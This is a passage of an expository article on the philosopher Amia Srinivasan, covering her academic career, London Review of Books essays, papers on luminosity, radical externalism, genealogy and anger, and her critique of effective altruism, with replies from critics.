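# Amia Srinivasan: career, philosophy and public writing

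## Education, academic posts and writing for a general public

Amia Srinivasan (born 1984) is a philosopher and the Chichele Professor of Social and Political Theory at the University of Oxford. She began in epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, and now works as much on politics and the history of feminism. Readers outside philosophy know her for *The Right to Sex* (2021), a book of feminist essays that became a *Sunday Times* bestseller, and for the long pieces she has written since 2011 for the *London Review of Books*, a British literary and political magazine. One of these, *Stop the Robot Apocalypse* (2015), criticised effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how people can do the most good with their money or work.

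### Yale, Oxford and London

Srinivasan lived in Taiwan, Singapore, New York and London as a child, moving every three or four years. In a 2015 interview, the Rhodes Project's *Amia Srinivasan Profile*, she connected those moves with a question she asks in much of her work: what should people make of the fact that their beliefs and values depend on where, when and among whom they happen to live?

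Srinivasan entered Yale in 2003 and took a BA in philosophy in 2007. Her *Curriculum Vitae* lists several undergraduate prizes for writing, including one for excellence in English and one for the best creative writing by an undergraduate. Her philosophy was literary too. She told Daniel Kodsi, in *Genealogical Anxiety*, a profile for an Oxford student magazine, that she wrote her final-year thesis on kitsch and read a great deal of Kierkegaard. She did hardly any analytic philosophy, the style, dominant in English-speaking universities, that emphasizes explicit argument and exact definition.

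Oxford is one of the main centres of that style, and she arrived there in 2007 on a Rhodes Scholarship, a grant for study at Oxford endowed by the imperialist and mining magnate Cecil Rhodes. At Corpus Christi College she took the BPhil, a two-year graduate degree. Her 2009 thesis was on armchair philosophy, which tests theories by reflecting on imagined cases, and experimental philosophy, which uses surveys and experiments to find out whether other people judge those cases the same way. She found the first years hard, and told the Rhodes Project she had feared that her mind "was being pruned" into a tool for technical argument and that she would lose the ability to talk about literature, art and politics. By 2015 she thought the fear was misplaced, because rigour, and even a bit of pedantry, had helped with those subjects.

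In 2009 All Souls College elected Srinivasan to a Prize Fellowship, a junior research post awarded by examination. Candidates sit papers in their own subject, which for her was philosophy, and general papers on politics, art, culture and sport. They then take an oral examination in front of the entire fellowship, which she found "a bit harrowing". The election probably decided her career. She had one more year of funding at Oxford and doubted that she was good enough to make a living from philosophy. Without the fellowship, she would have gone back to the United States for graduate school or law school.

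She held the fellowship until 2016. In 2014, during the fellowship, she finished her DPhil (Oxford's name for a PhD) under John Hawthorne and Timothy Williamson, two leading analytic philosophers. Her thesis, *The Fragile Estate*, collects essays on norms, philosophical method and how far people can know their own minds. She told Kodsi that working with the two men was "something of a conversion", though a partial one. She adopted much of Williamson's epistemology but not his view that philosophy's methods resemble those of the natural sciences. She had come to hope that the clarity of analytic philosophy would help her address the deep questions she associated with European philosophy after Kant.

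University College London gave her a permanent lectureship in 2015, and for about a year she held posts in both London and Oxford. Her courses at UCL included undergraduate lectures on "Knowledge and Reality", a graduate seminar on the "Genealogy of Belief", and another on feminism and philosophy. In 2016 she received a Leverhulme Research Fellowship for a project titled "At the Depths of Believing". In October 2018 she returned to Oxford as an associate professor and tutorial fellow of St John's College, a post she held for little more than a year. It combined university lecturing with teaching the college's undergraduates in very small groups.

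### The Chichele chair

The Chichele Professorship of Social and Political Theory belongs to All Souls and is named after the college's founder, Henry Chichele, a fifteenth-century archbishop of Canterbury. Its first holder was G. D. H. Cole, a socialist and historian of the labour movement. Isaiah Berlin followed, and set out his distinction between negative and positive liberty in his inaugural lecture of 1958. The next holders were John Plamenatz, a historian of political thought; the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor; G. A. Cohen, who rebuilt Marx's theory of history with analytic tools; and the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron. When Waldron left for New York University in 2014, Oxford left the chair empty for more than five years.

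Srinivasan's appointment became public in July 2019, and she took up the chair in January 2020. Daily Nous, the philosophy profession's main news site, noted in *Srinivasan Appointed to Chichele Professorship in Social and Political Theory* that she is the first woman and the first non-white person to hold it. Her publication record was unusual for the post, since only one of her journal articles by then, *The Aptness of Anger* (2018), had appeared in a journal of political philosophy. The *Philosopher's Annual* selected that article as one of the ten best philosophy papers of its year.

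Her other honours reflect her public writing more than her papers. The 2018 essay that gave *The Right to Sex* its title won the Marc Sanders Public Philosophy Award, and *Prospect* magazine named her one of its top fifty thinkers in 2019. In 2022 the book was a finalist for the Orwell Prize and the American National Book Critics Circle Award for criticism.

Much of her teaching is now on feminist thought. In 2018 she began a lecture course for Oxford undergraduates called "Feminism and Philosophy". When winham, Sagar and colleagues asked her for career highlights a year or two later in *Interview with Professor Amia Srinivasan*, she named only those lectures. Many students had come every week even though they weren't taking the exam. Since 2019 she has also taught a graduate seminar, "Feminism and the Future", with Sophie Smith. Srinivasan writes on her department's page, *Amia Srinivasan*,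 that they use the history of feminist thought to think about capitalism, work, technology, the state, reproduction and the environment. She also supervises graduate students in epistemology, political philosophy and feminist theory.

Srinivasan was an associate editor of the philosophy journal *Mind* from 2015 to 2021 and took the same role at the *Journal of Political Philosophy* in 2023. She and the legal philosopher Ruth Chang edited *Conversations in Philosophy, Law, and Politics*, which Oxford University Press published in 2024.

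### Essays in the *London Review of Books*

Srinivasan distrusts the phrase "public philosophy". She told winham and colleagues that it draws too sharp a line between real philosophy and a version academics produce for everyone else. She also said it encourages a rote application of philosophical ideas to practical problems, which is simplistic and at worst condescending. Her counterexamples were Bernard Williams and Derek Parfit, two eminent moral philosophers who wrote for the *London Review of Books*. She said of her own essays there, "I'm just writing about things that interest me."

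The London Review of Books page on her, *Amia Srinivasan*, lists pieces on free speech on campus, pronouns, octopuses, bestiality and sharks. She has been a contributing editor since 2018, but her first piece, *Armchair v. Laboratory*, appeared in September 2011, two years after her BPhil thesis. It reviewed a book by the philosopher Tamar Szabó Gendler. Srinivasan opened with Virgil's praise of the man who knows the causes of things, then suggested that such knowledge can be unwelcome. A person who traces the family tree may find slave owners or madmen in it, and a person who traces the origins of a cherished belief may have a similar shock. That worry about the origins of beliefs has since become the subject of her second book.

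The next year she reviewed Philip Kitcher's *The Ethical Project*, and in 2014 she published *After the Meteor Strike*, on *Death and the Afterlife* by the philosopher Samuel Scheffler. She starts from Epicurus, who held that death is nothing to us because we are never there to experience it. She replies that people care about things they will never experience. They want their lovers to be faithful, even if they would never discover a deception, and they want their children to be happy after they themselves have died. Scheffler goes much further, and thinks the survival of humanity matters more to each of us than our own survival, or even that of the people we love.

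Srinivasan remarks that this sounds a bit treacly, and Scheffler offers a thought experiment to make it less so. He imagines that you know you will die a natural death and that a meteor will destroy all human life thirty days later, or that humanity has become infertile, as in P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*. He predicts that in either case people would feel that their projects had lost their point and their lives their meaning. The infertility case is more revealing because nobody in it has to die early. If people would still despair, their despair cannot be about anyone's life being cut short.

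Some of Srinivasan's shorter pieces for the London Review of Books blog are about institutions she has been part of. In July 2016 she recalled arriving at Yale in 2003 across a picket line of clerical, maintenance and food service workers. A dean advised the new students not to hurry to take sides, since they had four years to think. The general mood among the students, she wrote, was "one of entitled disgruntlement". *Under Rhodes*, from March 2016, is about Rhodes Must Fall, the student campaign that began in Cape Town in 2015 and spread to Oxford, where students wanted Oriel College to take down its statue of Cecil Rhodes. Srinivasan, a Rhodes scholar herself, begins with the scholarship interview, where candidates are often asked how they mean to "fight the world's fight", Rhodes's phrase. She traces the outsized ambition that the scholarship has always demanded to his fantasies of empire.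 On her account, his outlook survives in how the scholarship selects people.

Animals are another of Srinivasan's long-running interests. In September 2017 she reviewed *Other Minds*, in which the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith treats the octopus as a separate experiment in the evolution of intelligence, because its ancestors diverged from ours long before either line had a large brain. Her subtitle, *What's it like to be an Octopus*, adapts Thomas Nagel's famous question about whether we can grasp how the world seems to a bat. The essay won a Sidney Award, the *New York Times* prize for the year's best essays, and an artists' workshop in Denmark copied out the whole text by hand, overnight, in large Roman capitals. She later wrote about termites and whales for the *New Yorker*. In *What Does Fluffy Think?* (October 2021) she wrote about bestiality, where the impossibility of asking an animal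 what it thinks makes uncertainty about its mind a moral difficulty.

From 2022 the essays follow the news more closely. She wrote on the overturning of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights in the United States, and then twice on speech in universities. *Cancelled* (June 2023) remarks on the mental flexibility it takes to believe that driving certain viewpoints out of universities can make them venues for free and open debate. It also cites the academic David Miller as someone who lost a job for expressing controversial views. Srinivasan later conceded in a letter to the magazine that she had not appreciated the full complexity of the case. Bristol University said it had dismissed Miller over standards of behaviour. *If We Say Yes* (May 2024) begins with an open letter that she had drafted, and with Oxford colleagues who had a policy of never signing open letters.

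### Psychoanalysis and the second book

In 2025 the London Review of Books invited Srinivasan to give one of its Winter Lectures. *LRB Winter Lectures 2010-2025* collects texts by earlier speakers, including Judith Butler on who owns Kafka and Mary Beard on the public voice of women. Srinivasan spoke about psychoanalysis and politics, and her lecture appeared in December as *The Impossible Patient* (2025).

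Srinivasan asks why political writers have gone back to the unconscious. She argues that they again feel a need for it as an explanation, though by psychoanalysis's own account it never left. Irrationalism seems to be taking hold everywhere, and the usual explanations, based on class and wages or on parties and beliefs, seem incomplete. Writers have therefore turned to repression, disavowal and the death-drive. They are also interested in the vulnerability that everyone carries from infancy, perhaps the most powerful people above all, as well as the kind that poverty, racism and sexism impose on some. She connects the revival with the period after 7 October 2023 and the war in Gaza, which she calls a genocide. She thinks the useful part of psychoanalysis is not exclusive to analysts, and that good political organisers may already know how to listen more than they speak, when to act, and how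 much unspoken fear and desire is in the room.

One reader complained that she had discussed dozens of writers but overlooked Jung. She replied in the London Review of Books early in 2026 that, by her count, she had discussed only six historical psychoanalytic thinkers in any detail, including Freud and the feminist Shulamith Firestone. She will return to the subject in two lectures at Princeton on 24 and 25 March 2027, titled "Psyche and the City", according to the Tanner Lectures' *Tanner Lecture on Human Values at Princeton University*. The first will cover explanations that attribute political violence to unprocessed historical trauma. In the second she will ask whether people can explain one another in psychoanalytic terms and still treat one another as rational persons.

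A similar difficulty lies behind *The Contingent World: Genealogy, Epistemology, Politics*, the book she has been writing, on and off, for most of her career. Its subject is critical genealogies, which are accounts of how a belief, value or practice arose that aim to change how we regard it. Nietzsche's *Genealogy of Morals* is the standard example, and she also recommends Simone de Beauvoir's *The Second Sex* and Charles Mills's *The Racial Contract*. The problem is whether learning that I hold a belief because of my upbringing, my class or a childhood fear gives me a reason to drop it. She was lecturing on this by 2011, and in her years at All Souls and University College London she described to Kodsi a book in three parts: the history of the anxiety such accounts provoke, its basis in the theory of knowledge, and its connection with radical politics.

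Before her feminist essays, *The Right to Sex*, appeared, Srinivasan said that she would return to genealogy afterwards. In spring 2024 she still listed her book on the subject as in progress. She was "currently at work" on it in July 2026, according to her college page, *Professor Amia Srinivasan*, and "currently finishing" it by October, according to her department's page, when she still held the Chichele chair. Two publications from 2026 continue older lines of work. One is an interview about anger with the philosopher Stephen Law, in the journal *Think*. *Whistling a Thin Tune* (2026), in the journal *Philosophy*, disputes Bernard Williams's attempt to cure philosophers of genealogical anxiety.

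## Knowledge, ideology and anger in her academic papers

Srinivasan's *Are We Luminous?* (2013) defends an argument from Timothy Williamson's *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) against a decade of objections. Williamson called a condition "luminous" if anyone who is in it is in a position to know that she is in it, and argued that almost no condition is luminous, not even being in pain or feeling cold. He was rejecting the view, held by many philosophers since Descartes, that people have special access to their own minds. On that view, someone who feels cold surely cannot be wrong about it in the way she can be wrong about whether it is raining.

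### A cold morning

A woman wakes at dawn feeling freezing, warms up very slowly and feels hot by noon. All morning she attends closely to whether she feels cold, so whenever she is in a position to know that she does, she knows it. Now divide the morning into milliseconds, from t₀ at dawn to tₙ at noon. If dawn comes at six, n is 21.6 million, and the change from one moment to the next is far too small to notice. Consider four claims:

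- At t₀ she feels cold.
- At tₙ she does not feel cold.
- Luminosity: if she feels cold at tᵢ, she knows at tᵢ that she feels cold.
- Margin for error: if she knows at tᵢ that she feels cold, she still feels cold at tᵢ₊₁.

These claims can't all be true. She feels cold at t₀, so by luminosity she knows that she does. By the margin for error, she then also feels cold at t₁. Repeating this reasoning implies that she still feels cold at noon, when by hypothesis she feels hot. The claims about dawn and noon are stipulated, so either luminosity or the margin for error must be false.

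Defenders of luminosity reject the margin for error. Williamson had based it on the idea that knowledge must be safe, meaning that I know something only if I could not easily have believed it wrongly. Suppose a prankster has covered my window with a screen that shows rain whatever the weather. If I look at it and believe, correctly, that it is raining, I still don't know that it is, because I would have believed it even if the rain had just stopped. The philosopher Selim Berker objected that safety alone doesn't yield the margin for error. If the woman stops believing that she feels cold at the same millisecond she stops feeling cold, she never believes it wrongly, and could know it right up to the last cold moment.

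Srinivasan answers that people, by nature, don't believe things at random. Someone who thinks a jar of 1,000 marbles holds a lot of marbles is disposed to think the same of a jar of 999, even if on a given day they happen not to. So at the last millisecond when the woman is cold, her belief is true, but she is disposed to hold the same belief a millisecond later, when it would be false. She could easily have been wrong, which is enough to rule out knowledge.

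Berker (2008) raised a deeper objection in *Luminosity Regained*. He argued that Williamson's argument requires feelings and beliefs about them to differ radically even under ideal reflection, which no serious defender of luminosity would grant. Perhaps feeling cold partly consists in believing, on careful reflection, that one feels cold. Srinivasan responds by appealing to confidence instead of belief. Just after the last moment at which the woman feels cold, she no longer quite believes that she is cold, but she is nearly as confident of it as before. Because that confidence is misplaced and the two moments are so close, she did not know that she was cold at the earlier one.

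This seems to me the weaker half of her case. Someone who has just stopped believing something has arguably made no mistake, and Srinivasan concedes that the rule about confidence does not follow from the rule about belief. She also concedes that a stubborn opponent can deny that neighbouring moments are really similar, but she argues that doing so has serious drawbacks.

### Three cases against internalism

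If Williamson and Srinivasan are right, people cannot always tell what is going on in their own minds. This is a problem for internalism, a popular view of justified belief. Internalists hold that whether a belief is justified depends only on the believer's mental states or, in the version Srinivasan mostly discusses, only on those the believer can detect by introspection. Two people who are alike in these states must then be equally justified. Externalists think justification depends partly on facts outside the mind, such as whether the person formed the belief by a reliable method.

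In *Radical Externalism*, Srinivasan (2020) uses three stories to argue for externalism. In one, Nour, a young British woman of Arab descent, has dinner at the home of a white friend. The friend's father is generous and polite, but Nour leaves convinced that he is racist against Arabs. She can't point to anything he did; she "just knows". He is in fact racist, and she has picked up subtle cues without being conscious of them. Srinivasan thinks Nour's belief is justified, and that it is knowledge, because it came from a reliable sensitivity to racism.

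Srinivasan imagines Charles, a new fellow of an Oxford college who comes from a working-class family. A colleague is surprised that he is so well-spoken, others sing the Eton boating song around him in the pub, and he hears that they call him "Chavvy Charles". He complains to the Master, who is working-class himself and whose judgement Charles has good reason to trust. The Master says that this is harmless fun and that Charles's background has made him oversensitive. Charles, who is in fact good at detecting classism, still believes that he has experienced it. Srinivasan holds that his belief remains justified, even though he can't explain why the Master is wrong.

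Srinivasan considers the case of Radha, who lives in rural India with a husband who beats her. Radha believes that she deserves it. Her parents, elders and friends agree, nobody she knows has ever disagreed, and careful reflection has led her to the same conclusion. Srinivasan says that Radha's belief is not justified, but that it isn't her fault either, because an unjustified belief can still be excused. If I run over your dog while backing carefully out of my drive, I may have an excuse for killing him, but I was not justified in killing him. Radha likewise has an excellent excuse for her belief, because her society has cut it off from the moral facts.

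Internalists would find it hard to accept all this as merely an awkward result, because the stories closely resemble the examples they have long used against externalism. In 1980 Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, a completely reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence for or against the existence of his power. One day Norman's clairvoyance leads him to believe that the President is in New York. He is right, but from his own point of view the belief is only a hunch. BonJour called it irrational and irresponsible, and many philosophers find it absurd to say that Norman is justified.

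Nour seems to be in the same position as Norman, with a reliable sensitivity that she doesn't know about and no grounds that she could cite. The paper's main challenge is to internalists who want to keep using Norman as evidence. They must find a relevant difference between the two cases, or explain why we should trust our reaction to Norman and distrust our reaction to Nour. The verdict on Nour supports externalism by itself, and her similarity to Norman also calls into question his use as evidence for internalism.

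Charles resembles Mary, who sees a red sculpture in a gallery and ignores an assistant's false claim that hidden lighting makes it look red. Most philosophers think Mary is then no longer justified in believing the sculpture is red. Radha resembles a brain in a vat that a computer has fooled into believing it has hands, and most internalists insist the brain's belief is justified.

### What ideology changes

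Srinivasan suggests that people react so differently to such similar cases because Nour, Charles and Radha live under what she calls bad ideology: widespread false beliefs whose function is to sustain a system of oppression, and which that system sustains in turn. When readers think about such conditions, they stop asking whether a person has been conscientious and ask whether she can see through the distortion. That question concerns her place in a larger system, and the answer depends partly on luck and on other people. This is why Srinivasan sees a kinship between externalism and the Marxist idea that workers' position in the economy can help them see how it works. Nour and Charles notice what they do because of their social positions, and they learned the concepts "racist" and "classist", directly or indirectly, from political communities.

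She admits that this only explains our reactions and doesn't show that they are correct. Perhaps readers just dislike siding against victims of racism. To test this, she imagines a world in which abortion really is wrong and a young man called Thomas, surrounded by people in the grip of bad left-wing ideology, senses that it is wrong. Srinivasan thinks abortion is permissible and dislikes the verdict that Thomas is justified, but she still feels drawn to it. It's a good test, but the reaction of one philosopher who already holds the theory is weak evidence. She adds that sexism and racism are far more common than clairvoyants, so if we have to give up some of our reactions, it should be those to the exotic cases.

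### Two replies

Zoë Johnson King (2020), in *Radical Internalism*, shares Srinivasan's politics but rejects her conclusion. She objects that each of Srinivasan's stories contains only one kind of oppression, which real life never does. Suppose Alice, a white woman, senses that Liam, a black colleague, is dismissive towards her because she is a woman. Liam says that people always hear him as aggressive because of stereotypes about black men, and reminds her of times when he went out of his way to be polite. Alice disregards all this. If she is right about Liam and reliably detects sexism, her position is the same as Charles's, but Johnson King thinks her belief is poorly justified because she has refused to consider how her own prejudices might be misleading her.

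Johnson King then raises a dilemma about the original stories. If Nour has even a vague grasp of the fact that people like her are good at spotting this kind of thing, her belief looks justified, but an internalist can say so too. If she has no such grasp, and the thought simply pops into her head, it is much less clear that she should believe it.

In a 2022 blog post, *Srinivasan's "radical externalism"*, Wolfgang Schwarz accepts Srinivasan's verdicts on her three stories and the usual verdicts on the old ones, but he doesn't think the pairs are alike. In his view, Norman has strong reason to distrust his hunch, since everyone knows that beliefs about distant people normally come through the senses, whereas there is nothing strange about picking up cues that one can't name. BonJour stipulated that Norman has no evidence either way, but Schwarz finds that hard to imagine, and when he manages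 to, he no longer feels that Norman is unjustified. He also doesn't think ideology is the whole explanation, because Nour's belief would seem just as justified if she had sensed in the same way that her host had Asperger's.

Schwarz uses probabilities to compare Charles and Mary. If Mary thinks that 0.1 per cent of things that look red are white things under red light, she starts out 99.9 per cent confident that the sculpture is red. If an assistant is, say, a thousand times more likely to call a white sculpture white than to call a red one white, her confidence should fall to about 50 per cent. Charles, by contrast, has already heard the Master promise that the college would welcome him and concluded that the Master was wrong. A second assurance from the same man shouldn't change his confidence much. Schwarz also contrasts Radha with the brain in the vat. The brain seems to see its hands,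 while Radha has mostly heard people defend a view, and Schwarz doubts that hearing a view defended is always evidence for it.

I think the replies most weaken the comparison between Nour and Norman. Both critics find that the more closely the two cases match, the less obvious the difference in our reactions becomes. Schwarz's treatment of Charles is less convincing, because the Master also offers an explanation of why Charles would be wrong, and Srinivasan meant Charles to have strong reason to take that explanation seriously. The critics disagree about Radha. Schwarz agrees with Srinivasan that she is unjustified and thinks an internalist can explain why. Johnson King thinks that a Radha who has tried hard to understand her situation is "fairly well-justified".

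That last disagreement is about what the word "justified" is for. Johnson King uses it to give people credit for epistemic work, such as looking for gaps in their evidence and asking how their own social position might distort it. She thinks calling Radha unjustified treats her as a helpless dupe. She also wants principles people can act on, namely that they should be humble about matters where they are in a dominant position and bold where they are in a marginal one. A standard that depends on facts nobody involved can check is little help with that. For Srinivasan, justification is a condition on knowledge, and the most valuable epistemic goods, like many other good things in life, are not available through individual effort alone. She thinks the notion of an excuse gives Radha all the credit she deserves.

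Schwarz doubts that there is a single question in dispute here, since "knowledge" sometimes means no more than true belief. Srinivasan lends his doubt some support in a footnote, where she says that, like Williamson, she thinks only true beliefs can be justified. On that view, Radha's belief is unjustified simply because it is false, regardless of ideology. An internalist will feel that the two sides mean different things by "justified".

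### The origins of beliefs

The Master replies to Charles with a small genealogy of his belief, telling him that he thinks this because of where he comes from. In *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, Srinivasan (2019) asks whether such accounts should ever shake our confidence in our beliefs. She calls the fear that they will "genealogical anxiety". An early example comes from the Greek philosopher Xenophanes, who observed that Ethiopians have dark gods and Thracians red-haired ones. Some philosophers now argue that evolution gave us our moral beliefs because they were useful to our ancestors, whether or not they were true.

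Srinivasan thinks the obvious argument for the fear, that a contingent origin takes away a belief's justification, is less promising than it looks. Externalism helps to show why. Even if I would have believed otherwise had I grown up elsewhere, I may still have formed my belief reliably, because I was lucky in my upbringing. She calls this "genealogical luck". It is uncomfortable to rely on, because I then have to suppose that I was luckier than all the people whose histories misled them.

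A genealogy can also show what a belief or concept does in the world. A history of the idea that women are naturally suited to housework might show who has benefited from it and how it has kept women at home. People who learn this may stop using the idea and so change the arrangement that depended on it, which is what "worldmaking" in her title refers to.

Bernard Williams thought philosophers could live with contingency more easily. In *Philosophy as a Humanistic Discipline* he argued that they need history to understand their own ideas, and that some of Wittgenstein's deepest insights remain undeveloped because people assume philosophy needs no other study. History may show that liberals never beat their opponents by standards both sides accepted. Williams thought this should trouble liberals only if they imagined that they could stand outside every outlook and choose among them. Srinivasan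 writes in her 2026 paper on Williams and Wittgenstein that she has read the essay perhaps two dozen times. She agrees that philosophy should not imitate the natural sciences, but the essay still bothers her. Radha's case illustrates the difficulty, because she can't step outside her outlook either, even though it is false.

### Anger that makes things worse

*The Aptness of Anger* (Srinivasan, 2018) opens with a 1965 debate at the Cambridge Union between the novelist James Baldwin and the conservative editor William F. Buckley. Baldwin said he had picked the cotton and built the railroads under someone else's whip, for nothing. Buckley did not dispute the history, but asked what black Americans should do now and warned that anger like Baldwin's would end in a violent confrontation.

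People have criticized anger in this way since the Stoics, and Martha Nussbaum is among the best-known critics today. According to Srinivasan, Nussbaum thinks political anger alienates possible allies and aggravates conflict, and recommends a spirit of civic love instead. Nussbaum also argues that anger is never fitting, because it includes a wish for the wrongdoer to suffer. Either the angry person believes that revenge will undo the harm, which is false, or she wants to lower the wrongdoer's status, which is morally suspect. Nussbaum allows one exception, which she calls "transition-anger".

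Srinivasan replies that people often want something other than revenge. If a friend betrays me, I may want her to recognise the pain she has caused, and recognising it may hurt her. But I don't want her to suffer in some unrelated way, such as by breaking her leg. Nussbaum could perhaps count this as transition-anger, but then much ordinary anger would fall under the exception.

Srinivasan grants, for the sake of argument, her opponents' claim that anger generally makes things worse. She argues that it may still be apt, by which she means a fitting response to how things are. An unfaithful lover who says "don't get angry, it will only make me cheat more" hasn't addressed whether the anger is apt. For anger to be apt, there must be a real moral violation, the angry person must know of it and be angry about it, and the anger must be in proportion. Lifelong fury over a white lie about someone's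 cooking is out of proportion. Anger at a friend who is reasonably but wrongly believed to have broken a promise isn't apt either, though the angry person has an excuse for it, as Radha has for her belief.

To explain what good apt anger is when it only does harm, Srinivasan compares it to the appreciation of beauty. Someone who knew all about the world's injustices and always acted rightly, but felt nothing, would be missing something. The comparison suggests that apt anger has some value of its own, though not how much, and she allows that giving it up is sometimes a sacrifice worth making. But oppressed people have to make that sacrifice more often than others do. She calls this "affective injustice", which means having to choose between a fitting emotional response to an injustice and improving one's own situation. Her example is the parent of a black girl whom boys regularly harass at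 school. The parent has to decide whether to tell her not to get angry, since anger will only make things worse.

In an interview for *Think*, also titled *The Aptness of Anger* (Srinivasan and Law 2026), Srinivasan returns to Buckley and is harder on him than before. She points out that he defended segregation and called black anger counterproductive because he knew how productive it was. Her new example is a Palestinian student in the United States who risks deportation if she speaks angrily about Gaza. A friend who advises her to keep quiet may mean well, but the need for the advice is part of the injustice. Srinivasan thinks that behaving angrily is part of feeling angry, so the student would find it hard to hide her anger. Non-violent movements do teach people to stay outwardly calm, but this takes long training and is much easier in a group.

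She told Law that she hadn't changed her mind about anything in the paper but would now put more weight on organisation. She thinks apt anger mostly backfires where no movement exists to direct it. If so, the painful choice described in the 2018 paper is partly a result of political weakness, and organising could make it rarer. She would also stress that much anger is not apt. She thinks some Trump voters are angry about losing a racially homogeneous America to which nobody was entitled, while others have real economic grievances but blame migrants for them. Many of those voters would say their anger is apt. Settling that disagreement means deciding which injustices are real and who is responsible for them, and Johnson King's complaint about facts that nobody involved can check applies to those questions too.

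## The case against effective altruism in "Stop the Robot Apocalypse"

On 24 September 2015 the London Review of Books published "Stop the Robot Apocalypse", Srinivasan's review of *Doing Good Better* by the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill. MacAskill was a leader of the effective altruism movement. He and his friend Toby Ord had founded Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge at least a tenth of their future income to charity, and he had then set up 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers. Srinivasan is hard on the book, but it also persuaded her to donate. Halfway through reading it, she set up a regular donation to GiveDirectly, a charity MacAskill endorses that gives cash to poor households in Uganda and Kenya.

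### How MacAskill counts

MacAskill wants people to do the most good they can, so he needs a way to compare very different benefits. His rough measure is the quality-adjusted life-year, or Qaly, which equals one year of life in full health. On the scale Srinivasan reports, a year with untreated Aids is worth 0.5 Qalys, a year with Aids on antiretroviral drugs 0.9, and a year of blindness 0.4. If the drugs would improve a 40-year-old patient's next five years and then give her five more, she gains (0.4 × 5) + (0.9 × 5) = 6.5 Qalys. Curing a blind 20-year-old who will live to 70 adds 0.6 Qalys a year for 50 years, or 30 in all. By this measure, someone who can pay for only one treatment should cure the blind person.

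The scale is open to doubt because it relies on what patients say about their own lives. Dialysis patients rate their lives at 0.56, while people who don't need dialysis guess 0.39. Srinivasan says dialysis may be less bad than it looks, or it may be so bad that patients forget how much better life was before.

MacAskill also asks what one more person would add, and what would have happened anyway. Britain has plenty of doctors, so an extra one saves few lives, and he estimates that a doctor in a very poor country does about a hundred times as much good. But if she saves 300 lives there over a 40-year career, somebody else would probably have taken the job and saved most of the same people. A financier who gives $50,000 a year for 40 years to the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets, can expect to save about 580 people who would otherwise have died, at $3,400 per life.

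### Where the numbers run out

MacAskill uses the same method for politics. He helped an Oxford student of philosophy, politics and economics decide whether to go into electoral politics. He calculated that one in thirty politically ambitious students on her course had become an MP. He combined this with an estimate of the resources an MP controls, and put the expected value of her running for Parliament at £8 million. (Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.) This was high enough to justify a political career.

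Srinivasan asks what value MacAskill would assign to becoming an anti-capitalist revolutionary. He would need to estimate the probability and value of an unrecognisably different world, perhaps with unrecognisably different people in it. She concludes that calculation is least useful for the questions where politics matters most. Researchers can compare deworming with textbooks as ways to improve Kenyan children's schooling. But when the figures are guesses, she argues, effective altruists rely on common sense like everyone else, and nobody needs a sophisticated model to see that American prisons need fixing.

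Effective altruists can answer that you should work on changing the system if the value of the changed system, multiplied by the probability that your work brings it about, is greater than the value of the best alternative. A one in 10,000 chance of a reform that saves a million lives is worth 100 lives in expectation, which is more than a donation that saves ten. Effective altruists who don't campaign for revolution say they are unsure that the value of the changed system would be large, because many attempts to redesign whole societies have turned out badly.

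This mostly restates the procedure she doubts, since nobody knows V or P. But people who refuse to calculate still have to choose, and they presumably think some efforts are too unlikely to succeed to be worth joining. In *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism*, the philosopher Brian Berkey (2017) relies on a weaker principle, that we have less reason to join an effort the less likely it is to succeed. That is hard to deny, and it doesn't require exact figures. Srinivasan could accept it and still think MacAskill's back-of-the-envelope calculation adds little.

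### The causes of poverty

Srinivasan's political complaint goes further. She reports that the word "oppression" appears once in MacAskill's book and that he doesn't address debt, imperialism, war or the exploitation of labour. In her view, he takes the world as given and asks what one more individual can add to it. She grants that effective altruists could in principle support a revolution if it did the most good, and notes that Engels worked at a Manchester mill to support Marx while Marx wrote *Capital*. But she argues that the movement has so far been conservative in practice.

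Jeff McMahan, the White's Professor of Moral Philosophy at Oxford, answers Srinivasan and several other critics in *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism* (2016). He dislikes their mockery, which he finds "suggestive of bad faith", and is especially scathing about critics who reveal in brackets how much they have given to charity. Srinivasan mentioned her donation in brackets but did not give the amount.

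McMahan accepts Srinivasan's description of effective altruism as individualistic but denies that this is a fault. "I am neither a community nor a state," he writes. He can decide only what he will do, given what other people will in fact do. He argues that some people should help the poor directly while others try to change institutions. He compares condemning the first group to condemning a doctor for treating the victims of a war instead of working to eliminate the causes of war.

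The analogy works against anyone who thinks reform is the only acceptable course, but Srinivasan, who gives to GiveDirectly, can hardly think that. It also assumes that treating the wounded doesn't prolong the war. McMahan takes the equivalent worry about aid seriously. He says the philosophers' criticisms haven't changed his mind, but he finds some criticisms from development economists "quite forceful" and cites Angus Deaton and Emily Clough. Charities can undermine state services that might have done more good. They can also keep popular discontent low enough for a dictator to survive, and he can spend on soldiers the money he would otherwise have spent on his people. Srinivasan's essay lists the sources of global misery but doesn't describe any such mechanism, so McMahan's concession provides evidence missing from her argument.

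Berkey distinguishes two claims the critics might be making. One is that reform would do more good than bed nets, in which case effective altruists should agree and work on reform. The other is that people should work on reform even where it is likely to do much less good, which he finds implausible. He told Knowledge at Wharton, his business school's magazine, that if millions of people were already working together to reform global institutions, one more person might well do the most good by joining them. As things are, that person has to weigh the effort's chances of success against the proven record of bed nets. He is also puzzled by people who would vote for much higher taxes to help the poor but won't give the same money voluntarily.

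Berkey's remark about the millions suggests the best version of Srinivasan's complaint. Suppose a thousand people can each save one life by donating. If all thousand campaigned together instead, they would win a reform that saves ten thousand lives, but with any fewer the campaign would fail. Each expects the others to donate, so each donates. They save a thousand lives when they could have saved ten thousand, and none of them has miscalculated. An effective altruist can answer that organising the thousand is also an option with an expected value, but a person who starts from her own next donation may not think of it.

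In *Effective altruism and systemic change*, Antonin Broi (2019) advises critics to examine the movement's working assumptions rather than its principles. One such assumption is diminishing returns, the idea that each extra pound given to a cause does less good than the one before. This holds fairly well for bed nets but less well for a political campaign, where the first supporters may achieve nothing and the last few may win the vote.

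### The most good, or some good

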